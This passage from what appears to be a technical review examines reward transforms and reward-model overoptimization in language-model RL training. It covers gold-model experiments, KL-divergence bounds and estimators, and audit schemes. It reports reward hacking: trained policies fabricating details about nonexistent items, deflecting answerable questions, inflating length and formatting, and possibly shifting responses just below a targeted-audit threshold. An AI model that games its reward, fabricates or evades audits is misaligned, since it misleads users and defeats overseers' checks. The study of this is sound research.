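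Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how dividing by the rewards' standard deviation, σ, affects the size of an update. With 0-or-1 rewards, the update is a contrast between the right and wrong answers, multiplied by σ under GRPO, which does the division, and by σ² under Dr. GRPO, which does not. When the number of right answers out of eight drops from four to one, σ falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The multiplier therefore shrinks by about a third under GRPO and by more than half under Dr. GRPO. The smaller reduction can help on hard prompts. In their controlled run, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

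A saturating reward is meant to make updates smaller. Under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, prompts on which the policy already has a large lead contribute little, so most of the update comes from prompts where it is behind. Adam limits this benefit somewhat. If all the prompts saturate together, Adam will gradually enlarge the steps again, although it will not restore the saturated prompts' share of an update or the reward's weight against the KL penalty. Removing the division has no comparable effect with ranks, because their spread is the same in every group.

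Dr. GRPO's published results provide little evidence about exploitation. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but they used a rule-based checker and changed both divisions at once. They also left out the KL penalty, explaining that it is meant to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker has no such limit.

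### When a bound does limit drift

If training keeps the KL penalty, a bounded reward sets a limit on how far the policy can drift. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1. The reference policy pays no penalty, so on the penalized objective it scores its own average reward. The best policy must score at least as much:

(its average reward) − β × KL ≥ (the reference policy's average reward).

Rearranging gives

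KL ≤ (gain in average reward) / β ≤ 1/β.

The same limit applies during training to any policy that scores at least as high as the reference policy on this penalized objective. Without the penalty, the argument gives no limit.

Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005, which limits the policy's divergence from the reference policy to 200 nats. For the centered sigmoid the limit is 100, because the reference policy's reward averages one half when its responses are compared with each other, and the reward can only rise by another half. Both limits are very loose. Choosing the best of 60,000 samples moves a policy only about 10 nats from its starting point. Gao, Shi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with no KL penalty, and after 150 steps the divergence was 123 under GRPO and 54 under their own method. β would have to be 0.05 for this argument to limit a sigmoid-trained policy to 10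 nats.

The bound can still matter a lot for particular responses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well. The odds between two responses therefore change by a factor of exp(difference in reward/β).

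Suppose the reference policy exploits a fault in the reward model 1% of the time. The exploiting responses have a sigmoid reward of 0.999, and the others have 0.990. In raw scores the gap is 2.3 points, so with β at 0.005 the best policy would exploit the fault essentially every time. With the sigmoid, the gap is only 0.009, so the odds of exploitation rise by a factor of exp(1.8), or about 6, and its frequency rises from 1% to about 6%.

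This result depends on the balance between reward and penalty, which normalization can change. Fu and colleagues' implementation of PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalizing, so both change by the same factor. GRPO normalizes only the reward. At any given step, dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation s affects the direction of the update in the same way as multiplying β by s. In the saturated group from the table, s is 0.0067, so a β of 0.04 restrains the policy only as much as a β of about 0.0003 would without the division.

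Bay and Yearick note that when a reward has only two values and groups are large, normalized GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the probability of the higher reward. This objective ranges from 0 to π, so the limit on KL divergence becomes π/β, or 628 nats at a β of 0.005. The two values no longer matter, so 0.990 and 0.999 have the same effect as 0 and 1. In the example above, the odds of exploitation now rise by a factor of at least exp(400), and the best policy exploits the fault essentially every time, as it would with raw scores.

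## What have experiments with a gold reward model established?

Gradient calculations show how strongly a reward pushes the policy, but not whether the policy's responses improve. Measuring that directly would take human ratings at many points in a training run. Gao and colleagues judged this too expensive, partly because the differences are often small and take many labels to detect. They used a gold reward instead, which takes nearly as little compute as the proxy score, so they could plot both over a whole run.

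### How the experiment works

The experimenter picks a strong reward model and treats its scores as the truth. A starting policy writes two responses to each prompt, and this gold model marks the better one, as human annotators would. A weaker reward model, the proxy, learns from those labels, and the policy then trains against the proxy alone. At regular intervals, both models score the policy's responses to held-out prompts. If the proxy score keeps rising but the gold score doesn't, the policy is exploiting the proxy.

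The proxy has to be weaker than the gold model for the simulation to resemble practice. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), experimenters usually choose a much larger gold model because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise compares a small model that imitates a large gold model to a production reward model that imitates people.

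Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as the gold model and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, a tenth of which they held back for validation. Each label marked the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one, so the labels had none of the noise that human labels have. They trained the policy, which usually had 1.2 billion parameters, using PPO with no KL penalty. They also ran best-of-n sampling against the same proxies.

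The two scores also need a common scale, because otherwise the gap between the curves would depend on arbitrary units. Besides recentering each model on the starting policy, Gao and colleagues set the variance of the gold scores to one and rescaled each proxy so that its predicted preferences matched the gold model's as closely as possible.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

In these experiments, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with two formulas:

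Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α controls the early rise and β controls the later decline, and each method has its own values for them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the very start of training, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

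Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted gold scores for up to 60,000 samples. They found no comparably good formula for the proxy score.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed, so a better reward model postponed the decline more than it sped up the early gains. The location of the peak is very sensitive to β. If α were three times β, for example, the gold score would peak at about 55 nats, and reducing β by 10% would move the peak to about 106 nats. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

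The finding most relevant to reward transforms is about the KL penalty. With a penalty, the gold score levelled off sooner, but at any given KL divergence it was no higher than without one. In this respect the penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested it with only one policy size and one proxy size. Still, it is a precedent for an intervention that flattens the training curve without improving responses at a given KL divergence. A saturating reward might do no more than that, so a test has to compare policies at equal KL divergence.

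In later work with newer models, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with between 600 and 300,000 labelled comparisons. The highest gold gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that proportionality were exact, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only 40%. They reweighted or selected responses from a fixed pool and trained no policy, so the result describes the limits of the proxy, not how a training algorithm behaves. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds in which fresh gold labels train a new proxy. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

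The gold score can rise and then fall even when the proxy score is bounded. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, lists of criteria that a response should meet, and measured quality with a different benchmark. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the rubric score climbed to 72%. The rubric score could not exceed 100%, but that still left the policy plenty of room to gain by exploitation. A bound can only help if the reward flattens before the policy starts gaining mainly from the proxy's errors.

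### Exploitation while the gold score stays flat

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that exploitation can grow for hundreds of steps while the gold score barely falls, although Gao and colleagues' curves might suggest that it becomes a problem only when that score starts to fall. In their terms, borrowed from economics, the proxy is a regulator, the policy is a firm, and "rent" is proxy reward without gold reward to back it.

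Their policies and proxies came from three families of small open models, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The gold reward was the average of two reward models of about 8 billion parameters, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Each family's starting policy wrote responses to the same prompts. The gold reward labelled 111,515 pairs, and they trained every proxy on data from this set. For reinforcement learning, they used only Qwen and Llama. They first matched the two proxies' accuracy at 79.8% on held-out pairs by giving the stronger Qwen model less data, then trained each policy against each proxy three times. Each run lasted 600 steps, with a KL penalty of 0.005 and no standard-deviation normalization. Every ten steps, all the reward models scored responses to 500 held-out prompts.

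To measure exploitation, they put all scores on one scale, using responses from the starting policies, and calculated a *capture index*:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

An index of 0 means that the gold reward rose as much as the proxy reward, 1 means that it did not rise, and a value above 1 means that it fell. The index is undefined for proxy gains below 0.25 standard deviations, where the ratio is unstable.

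The capture index is above zero even when training is harmless. The matched proxies had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward. If that relationship stayed linear and constant during training, each point of proxy gain would come with 0.71 points of gold gain, and the index would be 0.29. This value is only a rough baseline for separating ordinary measurement error from exploitation that training has amplified.

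By the end of training, the capture index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies, meaning that 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold score. In the first run that paired a Qwen policy with a Qwen proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed level, while the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Because the index averages over the whole run, it understates exploitation late in the run, when the gold score has stopped rising and all further proxy gain is exploitation.

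Across the four combinations, the gold score ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this small drop to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their runs. The evidence for this is thin. An exploratory run with a weaker penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations, while runs with stronger penalties lost at most 0.007, but each stronger setting was run only once. The policies finished between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points, so the penalty didn't keep them close.

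Behaviour can also change greatly while the gold curve stays level. Wang, Du and colleagues asked each policy 300 factual questions and 300 about studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. The honest response to a question in the second set is to say that the item can't be verified. The table gives the average results, with "fabricated" covering only the second set.

| Policy and proxy | Capture index | Correct | No answer | Fabricated |
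|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details almost every time, while those trained against the Llama proxy deflected, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. A Llama policy that had answered 35% of the factual questions correctly now answered 2% correctly, although its gold score on the ordinary evaluation prompts was barely below its peak. Those prompts seldom contained false premises or questions without an answer. On the starting policies' responses, the gold models scored fabrication 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations below honest uncertainty,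 so they could detect fabrication when a prompt elicited it. A gold curve can therefore miss faults that its evaluation prompts rarely elicit.

The differences follow from what each proxy scored highly. On the starting policies' responses, the Qwen proxy scored invented specifics 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above admissions of uncertainty. Neither proxy consistently favoured answers that gave in to a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold models scored these much lower, and training didn't make such answers much more common. Training amplifies an error only if the error raises the score. Squashing or ranking the scores would not remove such an error, since neither changes the order in which the proxy puts responses.

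To find what earned the unbacked reward, Wang, Du and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the responses and scored them again. With a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, removing lists, headings and other formatting eliminated 35% of the unbacked reward. With the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4%. Responses also grew longer, from 218 to 847 tokens in one combination of policy and proxy. Greater length may account for 14% to 30% of the unbacked reward, but this estimate is correlational and overlaps with the one for formatting.

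### Using the gold model for audits

In a further set of runs, Wang, Du and colleagues tested whether the gold model could be used to deter exploitation as well as reveal it. They trained the Qwen policy on the Qwen proxy's score for most responses but audited a random share. An audited response received its gold score, minus a penalty of F points for each point by which the proxy had overrated it beyond a set tolerance. They set the tolerance so that 90% of the starting policy's responses would incur no penalty, and they varied F and the audit probability together so that their product stayed at 1.

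A gold reward used in training is no longer a neutral measure, so the main outcome was a win rate, measured as how often two language models from the unrelated Gemma family preferred the final policy's response to the starting policy's.

| Training reward | Share audited | Judged win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Audits, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
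| Audits, F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Audits, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward only | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |
| Proxy with length penalty | 0% | 60.4% | 0.60 |
| Lower of two proxies | 0% | 61.4% | 0.22 |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). This is partly because rare, large fines produced large updates. With a 2% audit rate, a single fined response could have an advantage as low as −28.7, so a few fined responses dominated the training signal. Standard GRPO's normalization would limit such advantages, but it would also make the size of a large fine nearly irrelevant.

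The audits at 2% halved the capture index but left the win rate almost unchanged. A reward transform could likewise lower the measured share of exploitation without improving responses, so an experiment needs to report the gold reward or judged quality along with the ratio.

The targeted audits checked responses that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did. They achieved the highest win rate of any partial audit, but they also checked more responses than intended. The rule was meant to select 5% of responses and ended up selecting 8.2%, because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed. Per audit, targeted checks helped about as much as random ones. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more responses fell just below the audit threshold than a smooth distribution would predict, which may mean that the policy had begun to avoid the rule. The excess was 0.1% under random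 audits, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

### Applying the test to a transformed reward

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Wang, Du and colleagues tested a sigmoid, clipped or rank-based reward, but their method could test them with a small change. An experimenter would train one policy on raw proxy scores and another on the transformed reward, using the same proxy, prompts and starting policy, and save checkpoints from both runs. The experimenter would then use the raw proxy and the gold model, without the transform, to score every checkpoint's responses to the same held-out prompts.

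If a policy's lead over its reference rises from 4 to 8 raw points while its gold score stays the same, the policy has gained 4 raw points by exploitation. A gap computed from the saturated sigmoid would show almost none of that gain. Apart from ties, the average within-group win rate is constant, so computing the capture index from it would mean dividing by zero.

Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the gap between proxy and true reward also depends on the proxy's units and offset. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant always shows a gap, even though it ranks every response correctly. Wahi recommends reporting the two scores separately and, if a gap is useful, reporting how much it has changed from the starting policy. In a test of transforms, the experimenter should fix the scale once, using the starting policy's responses. Scaling each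 run by its own spread would give the runs different units, because a saturating reward can narrow the spread of raw scores.

Checkpoints need to be frequent, and the gold score needs smoothing. Wang, Du and colleagues simulated runs with no true decline. Taking the highest of many noisy points as the peak produced an apparent fall of 0.09 standard deviations, which smoothing cut to 0.02. Single checkpoints can also be unstable. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with one judge was 163 points ahead of a rival in gold ratings at step 450 and 41 points behind at step 460.

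Few published experiments come close to this design. For a saturating reward, the closest is Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' study of the log-sigmoid. They trained policies against a 220-million-parameter proxy and scored them with a much larger model, T5-XXL, that played no part in training. The policies trained on the transformed reward did better at every KL divergence tested. But T5-XXL learned from the same human preference dataset as the proxy, rather than labeling the data itself. The measure also suits a policy whose own reward levels off, because it counts the share of responses that score above a high percentile of the starting policy's responses and gives no extra credit for going further. For helpfulness this was the 85th percentile, which is also where the log-sigmoid begins to flatten. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues report consistent results with other percentiles, but an average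 gold score would have been a more independent test.

Other studies of bounded rewards lack a gold model. Fu and colleagues relied on a judged win rate. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) capped the reward for each token during text generation and used GPT-4 as the judge. Strong steering raised the reward but pushed the share of wins and ties below 40% when there was no cap, but not when the cap was tight. *InfAlign* planted misleading phrases in preference data and found that calibrated reward models relied on them less. This experiment tested the reward models, but not policies trained on them.

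There is even less evidence for relative rewards. Wang, Li and colleagues judged their score-derived win rates partly by whether images drifted toward a dark style. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained with GRPO on pairwise verdicts from a language-model judge. Its developers tracked each version of the training recipe with a held-out rating based on comparisons. The first version's rating peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, the second's levelled off early, and the final version's rose throughout. Because these comparisons are between whole recipes, they can't isolate the effect of the pairwise reward, but they do show that the held-out rating revealed a failure that the training reward did not.

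Each of Wang, Du and colleagues' runs took 7 to 9 hours on four A100 processors, so adding three runs with a centered sigmoid to their Qwen experiment would take roughly 100 processor-hours. That is too little compute to explain the gap in the literature.

### When the gold model shares the proxy's errors

The method cannot detect exploitation of errors that both reward models share. If both overrate a confident tone, both scores rise as the policy's answers sound more confident, and the gain looks real. Suppose the proxy score rises by 2.0 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, which gives a capture index of 0.40. If 0.4 standard deviations of the gold gain come from the shared error, the true index is 0.60.

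When the gold model labels the proxy's training data, it defines quality, so it cannot be wrong within the experiment. But the results may not carry over to people, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because reward models correlate substantially with one another. They add that a gold model captures only the mismatch between the proxy and its labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also used noiseless labels, but this simplification is less worrying. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, they found the same growth pattern with a slightly looser fit.

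When both reward models learn from human labels, as in Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' experiment, shared errors can directly distort the result. If annotators favoured lists, both models could learn to favour them. The researchers partly addressed this by also using a separate language model as a judge and by counting known shortcuts such as lists. These shortcuts were less common with the transformed reward.

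One response is to use several gold models. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a study of image generators, averages the scores from three image scorers after scaling each relative to the starting model. Averaging helps only if the scorers fail in different ways. Image generators exploited two of the three, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, in Wang, Li and colleagues' experiments, so those two can serve as gold models only while the policy isn't training on them.

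Wang, Du and colleagues' two gold models had a correlation of 0.925 and agreed on 91.4% of test pairs. Some of that agreement may come from shared training, because both models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The two Gemma judges, from an unrelated family, agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86% of the same pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5, from a third family, agreed on 87% of the pairs it decided, or about 79% if each abstention counts as half an agreement. Part of the disagreement is noise in the judges, since the two Gemma models agreed with each other on only about 88% of pairs.

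Two evaluation methods can agree on most single pairs and still disagree about which training method is better. When Wang, Du and colleagues rewarded the policy with the lower of two proxy scores, its final gold score was 1.78, against 1.67 with a single proxy. But its win rate under the Gemma judges was lower, at 61.4% against 66.6%. The responses had grown from 424 to 728 tokens, and the gold models may have scored long answers too high or the judges may have scored them too low. With only two runs, chance could also explain some of the difference. The same doubt would apply to a reward transform that beat raw scores by a similar margin on gold reward alone.

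Researchers can check the outside measure itself against human ratings. For example, in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the held-out rating predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM 5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. A match on overall win rate is good evidence about average quality, but it might not reveal a fault that appears on only a few kinds of prompt.

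## How does a comparison at equal KL divergence show whether exploitation fell?

A better final gold score does not prove that a transform reduced exploitation. Suppose two runs last for the same number of steps, one on raw proxy scores and the other on a transformed reward, and the second produces better responses. The transform may have steered the policy away from the reward model's errors, or it may just have slowed the policy down, so that training ended before those errors did much damage. An experimenter can separate these explanations by comparing the policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy.

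### Three possible effects

A transform may change only the plotted number. Under standard GRPO, for example, normalization cancels min-max scaling before the update.

A transform may also move the policy more slowly along the same quality-KL curve. Halving every reward does this. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for the halved reward is the same as for the original reward with a penalty of 2β, so the developer could have doubled the penalty instead.

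A transform may instead put the policy on a higher curve. A sigmoid shrinks some gaps between scores more than others, which changes how much probability each response gains. If less of that probability goes to responses the reward model overrates, the policy improves more per nat of KL divergence.

| Measurement | Only relabels the reward | Slows the policy on the same curve | Puts the policy on a higher curve |
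|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed reward | Flatter | Flatter | Flatter |
| Raw proxy score at equal steps | Same | Lower | Often lower |
| KL divergence at equal steps | Same | Lower | Could go either way |
| Quality at equal steps | Same | Lower early, higher once the raw-score run declines | Usually higher, but depends on speed |
| Quality at equal KL | Same | Same | Higher |
| Peak quality | Same | Same, but later | Higher |

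The transformed reward is flatter in every column, so these effects look alike on the training curve. Quality at equal KL and peak quality together distinguish them, provided that both runs last long enough to pass their peaks. A transform can also combine effects or lower the quality curve, as a ceiling might if it were so low that most good responses received the same reward.

Comparisons of other training choices have found both kinds of result. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) studied offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of preference pairs. Several loss functions gave similar curves of quality against KL divergence, with peaks of similar height at similar divergences. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared offline methods with online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses. On four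 datasets, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased for both, but online training generally gave better quality at the same divergence.

### A worked example

Gao and colleagues fitted the formula R = d(a − b ln d) to reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.4 for training on raw scores, and that a transform lowers b to 0.35.

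| KL divergence (nats) | Quality with b = 0.4 | Quality with b = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 9 | 1.68 | 1.85 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 40 | 1.66 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.94 |

With b = 0.4, quality peaks at 1.79 near 20 nats, and a raw-score run that continues to 100 nats ends at 0.79. Suppose the transform only slows the policy, leaving b at 0.4, and the transformed run reaches 40 nats in the same number of steps. It ends at 1.66, more than twice the quality of the raw-score run.

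Stopping the raw-score run early would have had the same result. That run also scored 1.66 when it passed 40 nats, and it scored higher at every point between about 8 and 40 nats. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, the run would pass its peak after 45% of its steps and reach 40 nats after 63%.

If the transform does lower b to 0.35, quality at 40 nats is 2.24. No checkpoint from the raw-score run comes close to that quality, so the transform has reduced exploitation and not only flattened the training curve.

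The two curves differ by only 0.07 at 4 nats, but by 0.58 at 40, so a comparison confined to small divergences could easily miss the benefit. A large gain at a small divergence probably has some cause other than reduced exploitation. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues reasoned this way when they trained a policy to be both helpful and harmless. At low KL, the policy was still too close to its starting point for much exploitation, so they attributed the log-sigmoid's advantage to the way it combines two rewards. At high KL, the raw-score policies declined and the log-sigmoid's advantage grew much larger.

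The formula is only a convenient description. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted it to results from methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. An experimenter should therefore measure the curve rather than extrapolate it from a few points.

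A single pair of checkpoints matched on KL divergence could also give the wrong overall impression, because the curves can cross. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty, the policy did worse than ordinary DPO at low divergences, even though its length-corrected win rate was higher. The penalty also didn't eliminate overoptimization.

### Why best-of-n sampling cannot benefit

A strictly increasing transform of one reward model's scores cannot change which response best-of-n sampling selects. If three responses score 1, 4 and 9 and the reference response scores 2, their centered sigmoid rewards are 0.27, 0.88 and 0.999, so best-of-n still selects the third. The same is true for every prompt and every n, so the transform changes neither the quality of the selected responses nor their divergence from the reference policy.

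*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) extends this invariance to a training method. The method trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling and uses each score only to find the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. A strictly increasing transform of the scores doesn't change that share.

Any benefit from such a transform must therefore come through training dynamics, where the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. This also provides an easy check, because if a sigmoid appears to improve best-of-n results, something else must differ between the two conditions.

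Ties are an exception. A hard ceiling is not strictly increasing, so best-of-n chooses arbitrarily among responses that reach it. A sigmoid can also create ties through rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, it rounds to exactly 1 once the lead over the reference passes about 6.2 points.

Combining reward models is another exception, because the transform can then change how responses rank by total score. In an example from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 99% and 45%. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Summing the log-sigmoids instead ranks the responses by the product of their chances, which is 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second. In best-of-n experiments with up to 191 samples, the transformed sum did better than a weighted sum of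 raw scores.

### A higher curve without less exploitation

Even with a perfect reward model, a bounded or ranked reward can produce a higher curve if the vertical axis shows a win rate. Suppose the raw score is exactly the quality of a response, and the reference policy's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Two ways of moving 2 nats from the reference policy give these results:

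| Method | Gain in average quality | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average score | 2.00 | 92% |
| Best-of-19 sampling | 1.84 | 95% |

Neither policy exploits anything, because the reward model makes no errors. Best-of-19 sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it gives up some average quality for a higher win rate.

The centered sigmoid raises a similar problem because it estimates the win rate against the reference policy. With an accurate reward model and enough reference responses, the best policy for this reward under a KL penalty has the highest possible win rate for its divergence, so a policy trained on raw scores can at best match it. A higher judged win rate at equal KL is still useful, but it may come from training on something closer to the evaluation metric rather than from less exploitation.

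An experimenter can check this by calculating the win rate that the proxy reward model predicts against the same opponent. Suppose the proxy predicts 92% for the raw-score policy and 95% for the transformed-score policy, while human judges report 75% and 78%. The transformed-score policy is better by 3 points, but the proxy overstates both win rates by 17 points, so the result is no evidence that exploitation fell. An average gold score avoids the mismatch if the experimenter compares it with the average raw proxy score.

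### What KL divergence leaves out

KL divergence counts every change in the policy's output, whether or not the change matters. If a policy learns to begin every response with a greeting that the reference policy uses once in a thousand responses, that alone adds 6.9 nats. A transform that avoided this habit would appear to improve quality at equal KL even if the policy exploited the reward model just as much. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

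Wahi uses a simple example to show that greater KL divergence from the reference policy does not always mean more exploitation. The reference policy chooses equally among three worthless outputs, and the proxy wrongly gives one of them a score of 1. A policy that chooses this output 40% of the time is only 0.013 nats from the reference. Another that chooses it 15% of the time is 0.280 nats away, about twenty times as far, but exploits the error much less.

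The amount of KL divergence used in optimization also depends on the optimizer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the responses and to overoptimize. They conclude that KL gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Comparing two runs of the same algorithm with different reward transforms is safer but still imperfect, because a transform that makes gradients noisier could increase KL without improving the responses.

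*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the usual KL formula for best-of-n sampling is an upper bound and proposes a better estimator. The bound is loose when a prompt has few plausible answers. For example, if the reference policy already gives the top-scoring answer half the time, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

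A policy may also exploit a reward model heavily while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's responses scores 1,000 points too high. Making such responses a thousand times more common adds about one point to the average proxy score but raises the KL divergence by only 0.006 nats. Quality hardly changes, so a plot of quality against KL divergence would not reveal the exploitation.

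This is also the clearest theoretical case for a bounded reward. Under a sigmoid, those responses could add at most 0.001 to the average. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, but the developer has to bound each response's reward, because bounding only the average score would not prevent it.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

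### Length and uneven drift

The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026), so longer responses tend to have a higher KL. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO increased an 8-billion-parameter model's average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. If the divergence stayed at 0.02 nats per token, the added length alone would double the KL from about 23 to 47 nats. The paper's own method improved the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no increase in length.

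Dividing KL by the number of tokens does not fully correct for length, because a policy could lower its average by adding predictable filler. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found only a weak correlation between length and KL. Some DPO runs with a length penalty matched the average length of runs with a tighter KL constraint but had higher divergences and win rates. It is best to report length, KL per response and KL per token.

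Averaging over prompts can also hide how unevenly the divergence is spread among them. Suppose every prompt follows the example curve with b = 0.4. If the policy moves 40 nats on each prompt, its average quality is 1.66. If it moves 4 nats on half of them and 76 on the rest, the average divergence is still 40, but average quality is only 1.31. A saturating reward could raise the average curve by spreading divergence more evenly, since it gives the policy less reason to keep moving on prompts where its reward is already high. Average quality would really improve, but the policy may still exploit the reward model just as much at a given divergence on each prompt.

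### Estimating the divergence

Exact KL divergence requires a sum over every possible response, so experimenters have to estimate it from samples. Let p be the trained policy's probability for a sampled response and q the reference policy's. The two most common estimators average these quantities:

K1 = ln(p/q)

K3 = ln(p/q) + q/p − 1

K3 adds a term to K1 that averages zero, so both estimators have the right expected value. K1 can give a negative estimate, although the true divergence is never negative. K3 avoids this but can be very unstable.

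Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested estimators of KL divergence on a small GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. Across 512 prompts, the average divergence was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the K1 estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16, while the K3 estimator averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Even with ten responses per prompt, K3 had a standard deviation of 0.79.

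Rare responses cause the instability. Suppose the trained policy produces a negative review once in 100,000 responses, while the reference policy produces it 30% of the time. Sampling that review once adds about 30,000 to the K3 total. A sample of 500 responses usually won't include the review, so the estimate will be about 0.3 too low, but when the review does appear, it raises the estimate by about 60. Amini and colleagues applied K3 to whole responses. GRPO code usually applies it to each token, where the ratios are less extreme.

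Rao-Blackwellization is a more stable method. At each position in a sampled response, it calculates the exact divergence between the two policies' distributions over the next token, instead of using only the token that the policy chose. It reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11, and it cannot give a negative estimate.

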